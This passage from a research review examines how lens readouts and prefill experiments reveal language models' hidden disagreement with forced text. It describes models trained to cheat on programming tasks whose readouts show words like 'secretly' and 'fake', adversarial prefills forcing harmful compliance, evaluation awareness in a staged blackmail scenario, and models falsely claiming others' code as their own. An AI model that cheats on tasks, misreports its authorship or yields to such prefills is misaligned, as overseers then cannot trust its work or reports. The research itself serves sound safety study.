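The same words could simply reflect a trained habit. Developers may have trained the assistant to add disclaimers when it plays a character, and the J-lens is designed to find words that a model is disposed to say later. "Disclaimer" could then appear even if the model had not judged the earlier turns. This explanation would be weaker if the word were just as strong in conversations where the model continued without adding a disclaimer.

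"Fictional" is also one of the two words that Gurnee and colleagues used to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. A machine-written conversation in which an assistant slowly changes character may simply look artificial. The researchers found a direction in the network that responds to unrealistic text and whose top words in the J-lens include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When they suppressed it during a staged blackmail scenario, the number of answers describing the scenario as a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. Claude can therefore represent a text as fake, and this can affect its answers, even when the representation has nothing to do with Claude's own character.

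The instruction itself may be responsible for the result in the roleplay condition. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations. But when they measured the property itself in the part of the vector outside the J-lens directions, it moved by no more than about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for text that really had the property.

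An instruction can thus put a word in the readout while the rest of the model's representation of the text stays much the same. "Fictional" after "play a demon" could be such a word, and need not mean that the model is monitoring how far it has departed from its usual self. The drifting conversations are better evidence because this explanation doesn't work for them. They would be more convincing with a control in which another model wrote equally long conversations that stayed in Claude's usual character. Without it, the readouts may reflect someone else's writing rather than the change of character.

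### Deceptive words after a forced "I"

Forced text can also be completely harmless. The experiment with the forced "I", mentioned earlier, used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages of this training:

- A baseline that had seen no documents about cheating and had had no reinforcement learning.
- A model trained on synthetic documents that describe specific ways to cheat on programming tasks.
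- The same model after reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly.
- The same model after safety training, which made it behave well in chats but did not fully stop the bad behaviour in programming tasks.

They gave each one 40 ordinary programming requests. Half asked only for a function, and the other half also included a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the top ten in the workspace layers at the forced "I".

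When the user asked for a function to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout at "I" contained "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three models, the deceptive words dominated. Across all 40 requests, the baseline's readouts contained almost none of the deceptive words, while the other three models' readouts contained many, whether or not the request included a test. None of the models showed these words on requests unrelated to programming.

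This content is unspoken, but it does not conflict with the forced word, since a model that intends to cheat can begin with "I" as easily as an honest one. The forced token only lets the researchers read every model at the same position, so the result does not show whether a model objects to the text. Gurnee and colleagues describe the finding as a representation of deceptive intent. Dehaene and Naccache, in their part of the commentary, take such readouts as clear indicators that the model has a space for covert deliberation.

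The model trained only on documents is a problem for both descriptions, because it already showed a good deal of the effect when it had read about cheating but not yet practised it in reinforcement learning. The words in the readouts may partly reflect the subject of its recent training, as Nanda warned about models with narrowly trained objectives. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect and safety training weakened it, so the readouts do change with the model's behaviour. But both kinds of training could also change how readily the topic comes up.

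It would help to compare the requests where a model goes on to cheat with those where it writes honest code. If "secretly" and "fake" were equally common in both groups, they would be little help in predicting what the model was about to do. The lower count over the first twenty freely written tokens may also have a simpler cause than a link to the model's identity. Those tokens include ordinary code and connecting words, which may leave less room in the readout for anything else.

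## How the length of the prefill changes the divergence

No published study seems to plot a lens readout against the length of a prefill. The existing lens results come from either very short or very long stretches of text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "BUT" appeared in the readout directly after the few tokens that committed the model to an option, while "disclaimer" and "fictional" appeared in drifting conversations of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. These results can't be combined into a curve because the text and the words of interest differ, and because the main result for the conversations pools all lengths.

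*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) comes somewhat closer, taking J-lens readouts at 11 points across the input, the reasoning and the output. But the points differ in who wrote the text and what it is for, as well as in how much text comes before them.

A longer prefill gives the model more evidence about who is speaking, so its predictions should move towards the prefilled text. But it also gives the model more chances to detect that the words don't fit the assistant, which should have the opposite effect. The closest measurements we have for these expectations are of the model's output. Some track how certain its predictions are as text accumulates, and others track which answer it gives after part of a reasoning trace.

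### More text as evidence about the speaker

To predict text well, a model has to take into account what the text so far implies about its author. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that before any forced text the model's predictions imply a 5% probability that the speaker holds B. Someone then forces sentences that are each four times likelier from a speaker who holds B than from one who holds A. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds by four:

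$$\frac{P(B \mid n \text{ sentences})}{P(A \mid n \text{ sentences})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4^n$$

In this invented example, the probability that the speaker holds B rises to 17% after one sentence, 46% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four. It illustrates how a few sentences can outweigh a strong initial expectation.

The surprisal of the forced text would fall at the same time. If a speaker who holds B writes such a sentence with probability 0.4 and a speaker who holds A writes it with probability 0.1, the first forced sentence has a surprisal of 2.2 nats and the fifth has a surprisal of 1.0.

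The calculation treats the sentences as independent evidence, which they are not. Once someone has written one sentence in favour of blockbuster games, a second is likely even if they are only arguing for the sake of it. Real models also seem to give each further piece of evidence less weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes mathematically how a model's behaviour changes with the number of examples in its prompt, and finds that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. Steering the model by adding a vector to its activations shifts this curve, so the model needs fewer or more examples to reach the same probability.

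*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model and calculates the context length at which a language model tips from one hypothesis to another:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here b is the initial log-odds of the new hypothesis, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α is how strongly the model discounts additional evidence. In the invented example, b is about −2.94 and γ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Without a discount, the tipping point comes after 2.1 sentences. With α = 0.5, it comes after 4.5 sentences, and the probability of B after four sentences is 46% rather than 93%.

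Few-shot prompts with false labels fit this pattern, since Halawi and colleagues found the taught error about twice as common with 40 examples as with none. Those two points are not enough to tell whether the effect grows gradually or sets in suddenly, as an S-shaped curve would suggest.

The example also covers only what the speaker prefers. A model could assign 93% to "this speaker prefers blockbusters" without changing what it would choose itself, much as a novelist can predict what a character will say next. The example also leaves out the possibility that someone else wrote the words.

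### When someone else may have written the words

The second expectation follows from the same rule once there is a third possibility. Suppose the model's predictions allow a 1% chance that the assistant holds A but someone else inserted the words. A forced sentence is four times likelier if the assistant holds B than if it holds A and wrote the sentence itself. If someone inserted the sentence, it is six times likelier, because it also has a slightly foreign style. This table compares the two versions of the example:

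| Forced sentences | Two possibilities: holds B | Three possibilities: holds A, own words | Holds B | Someone inserted the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| 4 | 93% | 4% | 48% | 49% |
| 6 | over 99% | under 1% | 30% | 69% |

With three possibilities, the probability that the assistant holds B first rises and then falls, so a short prefill would pull the model towards B and a long one would push it back. This reversal depends entirely on the difference in style. If inserted sentences were also only four times likelier, "holds B" would remain five times as probable as "someone inserted the words" at any length. A longer prefill can reveal an insertion only if the additional text contains something that fits an insertion better than a change of mind.

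Whether models make such an inference is an empirical question. Even a model that does might keep writing in favour of B, because a continuation normally follows from what came before.

Neither expectation is enough to predict what a lens would show. If the middle and final layers both move towards B at the same rate, the gap between their log-odds stays the same however long the prefill is. If only the final layers follow the forced text, the gap grows. A word such as "BUT" could fade after the first sentence or become stronger with each new sentence. Each kind of divergence should therefore be plotted separately against prefill length.

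### How surprise accumulates

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions, which reflects how certain a model is, not which option it favours. They report that post-trained models across families and sizes have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on text from elsewhere.

Part of the reason appears to be how surprising the incoming tokens are. In the experiment in which they appended a single token to a fixed context, they fitted the relation

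$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

where S is the surprisal of the appended token, and H and H′ are the entropies of the predictions before and after it. The slope a was similar in chat and in web text. The constant β was close to zero for web text, in both the base and the post-trained model, but strongly negative in chat. So at the start of a chat reply, entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

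The chat measurements come from 20 prompts and cover only the first token of the reply, so they don't show whether the drop continues at the hundredth token. If every token had this effect, a fluent prefill would make the model more and more certain.

In a second experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey tracked entropy over longer stretches of text. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 1, where the average surprisal of the tokens equals the entropy of the predictions, entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures, the program picks likelier tokens, and entropy fell as these accumulated. At a high temperature, it rose. In this model at least, the change in entropy depended on whether the tokens were more or less surprising than the model's predictions implied,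 and more text did not by itself make the predictions more certain.

In a forced passage, entropy should therefore rise at the words that name the unexpected option and then fall again, unless the passage's style or arguments keep it surprising.

The experiment with openings such as "Haggis is" partly tests this. After an unplanned topic, the post-trained model's entropy was higher on average over tokens 6 to 300, so the effect outlasted the forced words, which were only a few tokens long. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two conditions, but the figure's caption and the discussion agree on this direction.) The first fifty tokens alone could account for the higher average, though, and the researchers did not vary the length of the opening separately. The result does not show how quickly the effect fades or whether a longer opening would strengthen it.

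Asvin G. and Lindsey also found causal evidence that the model's internal record of surprise affects its output entropy. Entropy rose when they moved the vectors in the first half of the network towards those typical of surprising tokens, and fell when they moved them the other way. Moving the vectors along directions that only tracked the entropy of the model's next prediction had almost no such effect. A study of prefill length could use the same intervention to hold surprise constant as the forced argument gets longer.

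### Reasoning traces cut at different lengths

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about length. Ballon and colleagues used five open-weight models, three from Qwen3 and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (198 questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each).

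The model first writes a complete reasoning trace, which the researchers cut after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its tokens. They put each partial trace back into the model's turn, add a marker that ends the reasoning, and record the probability of each answer letter as the next token. These probabilities come from the model's final output, not a lens, but they give a distribution over the same answers at every length.

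Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was between 31% and 42% with no reasoning, depending on the model, and between 49% and 73% with the full reasoning trace. The probability of the model's eventual answer also rose overall as the trace got longer. But it rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model could become more confident without getting closer to the correct answer.

More text alone did not cause the improvement. Ballon and colleagues replaced the partial traces with three kinds of text of the same length and compared accuracy with no reasoning at all:

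| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace for the question | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The original tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The ranges cover all models and both question sets. The content of the trace clearly matters most, though some of the benefit remains when the words are out of order.

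In these tests, the model was mostly reading its own reasoning. A second experiment is closer to a prefill that someone uses to change a model's answer. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces after which one model gave a wrong answer and placed them in the turn of another, usually stronger, model. This second model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first. The table shows how often it answered correctly and how often it repeated the first model's wrong answer, again as ranges over pairs of models:

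| Questions and condition | Correct, after 20% of the trace | Correct, after 80% | Same wrong answer, after 20% | Same wrong answer, after 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, answers at once | 21–34% | 16–25% | 28–51% | 50–66% |
| GPQA Diamond, continues reasoning | 43–68% | 26–50% | 15–33% | 30–57% |
| MMLU-Pro, answers at once | 14–30% | 9–24% | 28–42% | 57–75% |
| MMLU-Pro, continues reasoning | 46–69% | 21–45% | 14–24% | 40–60% |

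Longer traces made the second model more likely to repeat the mistake, which supports the first expectation. Giving the model room to continue reasoning helped at both lengths but did not remove the effect.

Question difficulty probably confounds the comparison between 20% and 80%, however. At each length, Ballon and colleagues included only the questions the first model got wrong at that length. Its accuracy rises along the trace, so the questions it still gets wrong after 80% are probably harder on average than those it gets wrong after 20%. The second model would then do worse on them even if trace length had no effect. Using the same questions at every length would remove this problem.

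The traces also differ in how strongly they support the wrong answer. If the first model is forced to answer after 20% of its trace, it may only be guessing, and the trace may hardly mention the option it picks. After 80%, the model may already have settled on that option. The second model could be responding more to the trace's stronger support for the option than to the additional tokens. Because the cuts are percentages, 20% of a long trace can also contain more tokens than 80% of a short one.

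These questions also have correct answers, and a wrong trace may persuade the second model or give it mistaken intermediate results that it can't easily check. A passage praising blockbusters doesn't persuade or mislead a model in the same way, so the numbers may not apply to preferences.

### What else changes with length

A longer prefill moves the readout to a later position, and predictions differ by position even without a prefill. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) examined the 1% of tokens in each reasoning trace on which models' predictions differed most. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through, and by 20% they were hardly more common than elsewhere. The paper suggests that a model chooses its approach in the early part of the trace. Lengthening the prefill may therefore move the readout from the part where the model chooses its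 approach to the part where it carries that approach out.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged their J-lens over the positions in a thousand sample texts, so it may also work less well at positions beyond the length of those texts. If its readouts weaken late in a long prefill, the concept may be fading, or the lens may no longer fit.

A longer prefill by another author also contains more stylistic clues that the assistant did not write it. Wang and colleagues found that a prefill's style mainly affects whether models identify it as foreign, while the option it argues for mainly affects whether they move away from it. Unless an experiment separates style from the option argued for, a longer prefill could strengthen the effects of both. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show how length changes these effects, because all their prefills at the start of an answer had between 15 and 30 words.

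The last few words may matter more than everything before them. *Belief or Circuitry?* presents this as a choice between a model that accumulates evidence about the structure behind a text and one that copies recent tokens. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was less accurate with its complete reasoning trace than with 90% of it. Of its traces, 27% contained a formatting command that draws a box around an answer, and this command made the model more likely to answer "A". A curve of accuracy against length would drop at the end for a reason unrelated to the amount of reasoning.

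Finally, different points on the curve can average over different texts. *The Value Axis* (2026) tracks a model's activations along one direction through its solutions to mathematics problems, averaging over blocks of 500 tokens. Only solutions long enough to reach a block contribute to its average. If longer solutions tend to be for harder problems, the average can change from block to block even when the value is constant within each solution.

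### An experiment on length

To separate these effects, one could ask a model with a stable preference for indie games to choose between them and blockbusters, and force passages that differ in one respect at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The number of sentences praising blockbusters, with neutral sentences about games making up the rest | Total length | Amount of argument |
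| The number of neutral sentences before the argument | The argument | Position |
| Whether the argument comes at the beginning or the end | All sentences and the total length | Recency |
| Whether the wording is the model's own or another model's | The argument and the approximate length | Style |
| Whether the passage calls blockbusters "perhaps a little better" or "clearly better" | The number of sentences | Strength of commitment |

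Every passage would end with the same forced words, such as "so the games I would choose are". These words would be at the same position in every comparison except the one on position. The same questions would appear at every length, and each passage would have a counterpart that praises indie games. The model could write its "own" version if asked to argue for blockbusters, though that text would still be off-policy in the new context.

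At the last forced word, the researchers would record the odds of "indie" against "blockbuster" at every layer with both the logit lens and the J-lens, and the same odds in the final output. A suitable measure comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which tracks how far a series of findings moves a model from its initial prediction. Adapted to this experiment, it would be

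$$\text{shift}_n = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{odds of "blockbuster" after } n \text{ sentences}}{\text{odds of "blockbuster" after } 0 \text{ sentences}}$$

The measure starts at zero for every question, however strong the model's preference was. A sentence that multiplies the odds by four adds about 6 units. Because the measure uses odds, it does not change if the probabilities of both words fall by the same factor, which could happen when entropy rises.

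If the middle layers and the final output shift by the same amount as the argument grows, the forced text changes the prediction well before the last layers. If the final output shifts towards blockbusters but the middle layers keep favouring "indie" as strongly as before, the gap between them widens with every sentence. A shift that grows and then reverses would fit the example with three possibilities, particularly if the reversal came earlier with another model's wording. If the shift nearly vanished when the argument came at the beginning, the model's prediction would mostly depend on recent text.

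The researchers should measure unspoken content separately, because "BUT" may be strongest at the first sentence and weak by the end of the passage. They could read the probability of "BUT" after every sentence and compare it with the probability in the counterpart passage that praises indie games. They should compute the J-lens from texts at least as long as the longest passage.

Researchers could then let the model continue, and either ask for its preference in a new turn or have it select a game through a tool. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses both stated answers and actions to define a shift in belief. Comparing these answers and actions with the readouts would show whether a preference that persists in the middle layers predicts what the model does once it is no longer continuing the prefill.

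Suitable questions already exist. Wang and colleagues generated 1,527 questions with OpenAI's GPT-5, and for 667 of them, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer to all seven rewordings.

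## Whether the model recognizes that its words were supplied

When "BUT" appears in a readout after a forced choice, the network has computed something that conflicts with the text, but it hasn't necessarily computed that someone else wrote the text. Similarly, a person can disagree with their old diary without doubting that they wrote it.

Here, a model recognizes a prefill if it represents the words as coming from outside. Researchers usually test for this indirectly, by asking the model whether it wrote the words (prefill detection) or by checking whether it returns to the answer it would otherwise have given (prefill resistance). Both differ from recognition, because a model may recognize a prefill but say it wrote the words, or resist a prefill that it represents as its own mistake.

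### How often models detect and resist a prefill

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues measured both in eight models. For each model, they used only the questions to which it always gave the same answer, at least 327 of the 1,527. They placed the prefill in the reasoning, at the start of the answer or in an earlier turn. In the main results, the tested model had written the prefill itself after being told to argue for a given option, so the style was fairly close to its own.

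After the model had continued the text, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. It could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of prefills caught} + \text{share of untampered replies accepted})$$

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, because it accepts every untampered reply but detects no prefills. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on tampered reasoning and never rejected an untampered reply, so it detected about 35% of the prefills (2 × 67.6 − 100). Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89%. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none.

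The table shows how detection and resistance combined in Opus 4.5 when the prefill contained an argument against its preference. Wang and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the others can be derived from the detection rates to within about a point.

| Place of the prefill | Caught and resisted | Caught but followed | Resisted but not caught | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
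| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Across all models, places and directions of argument, the detection score and the resistance rate barely correlate (r = 0.08). This correlation compares average rates, so the two could still be linked within a single model. With tampered reasoning, Opus resisted about 69% of the prefills it detected and 38% of those it missed. With a prefill at the start of the answer, the rates were nearly equal, at 20% and 18%.

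Where resistance and detection are linked, resistance may cause detection. The researchers asked their question after the model had finished, so a model that had changed course could find the contradiction in its own turn. In one case, Opus wrote that the reasoning favoured "saltwater" while the answer was "freshwater", and concluded that someone had tampered with it.

The 35% also depends on how the question is asked. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on tampered reasoning rose to 96%. When the question didn't mention prefill attacks, it did worse than with the standard wording. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in each conversation and just asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they rarely did.

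### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues wanted to separate a prefill's wording from the option it argues for, so they had four other models rephrase each prefill while keeping its arguments. They also compared prefills arguing for the tested model's preferred option with prefills arguing for the other option.

In the three Claude models, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 22.7. Arguing for the dispreferred option multiplied them by only 1.7 to 1.8, and this effect was not statistically significant in the smallest of the three. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since its detection depended on the option and not on the wording. Across the eight models, arguing for the dispreferred option multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, while the wording had small effects in both directions.

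Detection by style is easy to defeat. When the researchers gave whoever wrote the prefills five of Opus's natural replies to imitate, the share that Opus detected fell from 34% to 6% in the reasoning and from 35% to zero at the start of the answer. When prefills were rewritten in unusual styles, Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of those in capital letters as not its own, but 96% of those in a cutesy internet dialect. A low score on ordinary prefills can therefore mean that their style was too close to the model's own, not that the model can't detect prefills at all.

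Stronger preferences increase resistance to prefills but don't improve detection. On questions about ethics and about the model's own goals, Opus resisted 87% of the prefills in its reasoning, compared with 49% on everyday questions. Its balanced accuracy at detecting them was 53%, close to chance, compared with 67% on everyday questions. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called its earlier answer "overthinking". It almost never said that the words weren't its own.

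"BUT" after a forced choice looks more like a sign of resistance than of recognition that the choice was supplied. It was strongest when the choice went against the model's preference, whereas preference has little influence on whether the Claude models call a text foreign. A readout that reflected authorship should change when another model rewrites the same argument.

### Cues that have nothing to do with authorship

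Wang and colleagues had another model sort the reasons Opus gave for its verdicts. For tampered reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. The researchers had added this tag because some developers don't allow prefills in a model's real, hidden reasoning. But the untampered replies they print as examples contain the same tag, and Opus accepted replies of this kind, so the tag can't be the whole cause of its verdicts, even if it is the reason Opus gives.

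The evaluation software accidentally introduced some cues. When the researchers reloaded saved conversations, the program attached a tag with a message identifier to text by GPT-5.2. The tag did not appear in the program's viewer, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat conversations, and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks.

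GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim a programming solution as their own if it worked. When Gemini was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the repair and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful solutions.

These cues help explain why results don't carry over between settings. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88% of transcripts in which the earlier assistant turns described seriously harmful actions. The researchers had no such transcripts that the model had written itself, so they couldn't measure a false-positive rate, and the model might deny writing anything that harmful.

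### Disowning a harmful answer

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested self-reports about harmful answers. They forced ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to start complying with harmful requests. In the next turn, they asked the question Lindsey had used, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

When the prefill changed whether a model refused, the models claimed the answer as intended in 25.3% of cases on average. Qwen3-14B distinguished best between prefilled and unforced answers. It claimed 12.7% of the prefilled answers, a rate 74 percentage points lower than for the unforced ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds at similar rates or claimed the prefilled answers more often.

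In the remaining three quarters of cases, the Llama models mostly explained that the answer violated their policies, and the Gemma models that their safety protocols had failed. The Qwen models usually said only that they had not intended the answer. These replies are not enough to count the cases as recognized prefills. When the prefills were harmless and unrelated to the request, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B claimed them as their own about as often as they claimed answers they had actually written, so they had apparently been reacting to the harm. The two larger Gemma models distinguished harmless prefills from their own text at least as well as they did harmful ones, so they must have used a cue other than harm.

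Nguyen and colleagues also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not there had been a prefill, although they had described many of the same responses as accidents. A model's answer therefore depends on whether the question suggests an accident or tampering, so one question is not enough to establish what the model recognizes.

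### Comparing the answer with what came before it

The experiments described so far show what models output, but not how they determine whether their words were supplied. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the mechanism by replacing stored attention entries, in the experiment mentioned earlier. They instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then state whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

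The entries are two vectors, a key and a value, that each attention head stores for every position and that later positions consult. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced only those at the user's tokens, in two ways:

- The model freely answered the request to think of a food and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the entries with those from "Describe haggis", it reported one. This worked in all eight topic areas, though in some only if the replacement came at a particular time.
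- The researchers put "Haggis is" after the request to think of a food. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. With entries from "Describe haggis", it fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement changed the verdict even when the researchers made it just before the model began to assess the completed answer. So the network seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict, rather than as it reads the forced words.

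One would expect it to use the signal that tracks how surprising each token was, since this signal also affects the entropy of the model's predictions. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey computed the output of attention at each layer with the original and the replaced entries, and split the difference into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{attention}} = \Delta_{\text{surprise and entropy}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

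Adding only the part along the directions that track surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect. A forced token can therefore be very surprising to this model and raise its entropy without that signal producing the verdict that someone prefilled the answer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention at the user's tokens and compares it with the text. The result is consistent with this, but those positions also store the request itself. After the replacement, the model in effect has a request to describe haggis. It could detect that an answer about pizza doesn't match that request without having stored a plan to write about haggis. A cleaner test would change the planned topic and leave the request the same.

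### Making a forced word seem intended

Lindsey's experiment with forced words such as "bread" comes closer to this, because the request stays the same. He ran it on 50 pairs of a sentence and a forced word. To the activations at the sentence, he added either the vector for the forced word or, as a control, the vector for an unrelated word.

In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the matching vector made the model disown the word less often, but only in a limited range of layers. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the same vector later, at the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. What the network represented before the forced word therefore influenced whether the model accepted it.

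Lindsey distinguishes two ways the model could recognize that a word was supplied. It could use a stored prediction of its reply, or it could work out again from the sentence what it would have said. The experiment favours the stored prediction but does not rule out the other explanation. Adding "bread" to the sentence's vectors may tie the sentence more closely to bread, so that the model would predict the word when it works out its reply again. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, which would reveal damage to the wording but might miss a shift in meaning. He also points out that the two mechanisms are ends of a spectrum, because attention can read from any layer in between.

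When Opus 4.1 accepted a forced word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Its answer to "did you mean that?" can depend on an earlier internal state even if the explanation that follows is made up.

### The entropy objection

Other researchers have mostly followed up a different experiment in Lindsey's paper. In that experiment, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

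The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* repeats this experiment on 14 open-weight models and offers a simpler explanation. Without an added vector, a model usually assigns a high probability to "no". Adding any strong vector disturbs the network and makes its output less certain, which brings the probabilities of "yes" and "no" closer together. If the model then outputs "yes", the vector is still active and makes the concept's name the most likely next word.

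Several results support this. Adding a vector also pushed models towards "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the push was no stronger for the question about injected thoughts, though individual models differed widely in both directions. In another test, the question named one concept while the vector represented either that concept or a very different one. The matching vector did not push any model towards "yes" significantly more than the other vector did. A final test used questions whose correct answer is "yes", where lower confidence should favour "no". Some models moved towards "no" and others didn't.

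The objection is weaker against the experiment with forced words. If extra uncertainty alone made the model accept "bread", a vector for an unrelated word should have worked as well, but Lindsey counted only the reduction beyond what such vectors produced. According to the blog post, some models do use earlier internal representations to judge whether a prefilled word was theirs, but this does not count as introspection because introspection requires the model to represent its own state as a state.

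Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that a single simple confound can't explain how models detect injected thoughts. They report no false positives across varied prompts, but this doesn't answer the entropy objection by itself, because researchers measure false positives without adding a vector, so nothing disturbs the model. They give better evidence by tracing detection to computations spread over many feed-forward networks. They also find that the ability arises in post-training, as does the entropy advantage for a model's own text.

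### A signal that the output understates

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided one of these problems by removing the vector before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. They added the vector to layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while the model processed the first turns of a conversation with fixed wording. When they asked the question, only the stored keys and values from those turns could still carry any trace of the vector.

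An injection raised the probability of "yes" in the output only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the logit lens showed that, from about layer 48, "yes" became more likely after an injection than without one. The gap was largest around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" came close to 100%, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

Prompting brought some of this signal into the output. After the model read a text explaining how a language model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this form of the question. But the same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B worse at the task.

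The entropy objection still applies to part of this result. As a control, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked questions with obvious answers, whose probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. If the probability of "yes" on a control question started at 0.001%, the same factor would raise it only to 0.08%, which is also a change of less than 0.2 points. On questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, this shift was larger than the shift on the question about injected thoughts.

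The model's ability to identify the injected concept is harder to explain by uncertainty. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read its choice with the logit lens. Under the best prompt, the choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. At layer 62, the model picked "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where that was correct, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

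Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar rise and late fall of "yes" in two larger models. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that identifying the concept shows only that the injected vector still has an effect, not that the model recognizes it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and they don't know why the signal weakens. Post-training may teach models to deny having internal states, or "no" may be the more likely answer in their training text.

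All of this concerns vectors added to the network, not forced words. The same method would work for a prefill, and Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to test because its weights are public and it almost never reports ordinary prefills. One could ask the model who wrote the earlier text, then use the lens to compare the probabilities of "me" and "not me" at every layer, both for prefills and for the model's own replies to the same questions. If "not me" became more likely in the middle layers only after a prefill, those layers would contain information about the insertion that the model's answer leaves out. The prefills would have to match the model's style closely, or the difference might only reflect unfamiliar writing.

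## How well lens readouts detect a hidden disagreement

Lens readouts can differ on average between two groups of texts and still be of little use for judging a single text. To use a lens as a detector, a researcher turns each readout into a score, such as the total probability of "wrong", "false" and "but", and flags every text that scores above a threshold. The detector can miss a real disagreement or flag a text that has none.

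Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the 0.5-is-chance score from the prompt-injection results. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a disagreement gets a higher score $s_+$ than the score $s_-$ of a randomly chosen case without one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_+ = s_-)$$

### What a fair test needs

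Counting a readout's errors requires knowing whether the model disagrees in each case. An experimenter who forces tokens knows which words are forced, but not whether the model still "disagrees" with them ten sentences later. The best available label is probably a stable preference measured before the prefill.

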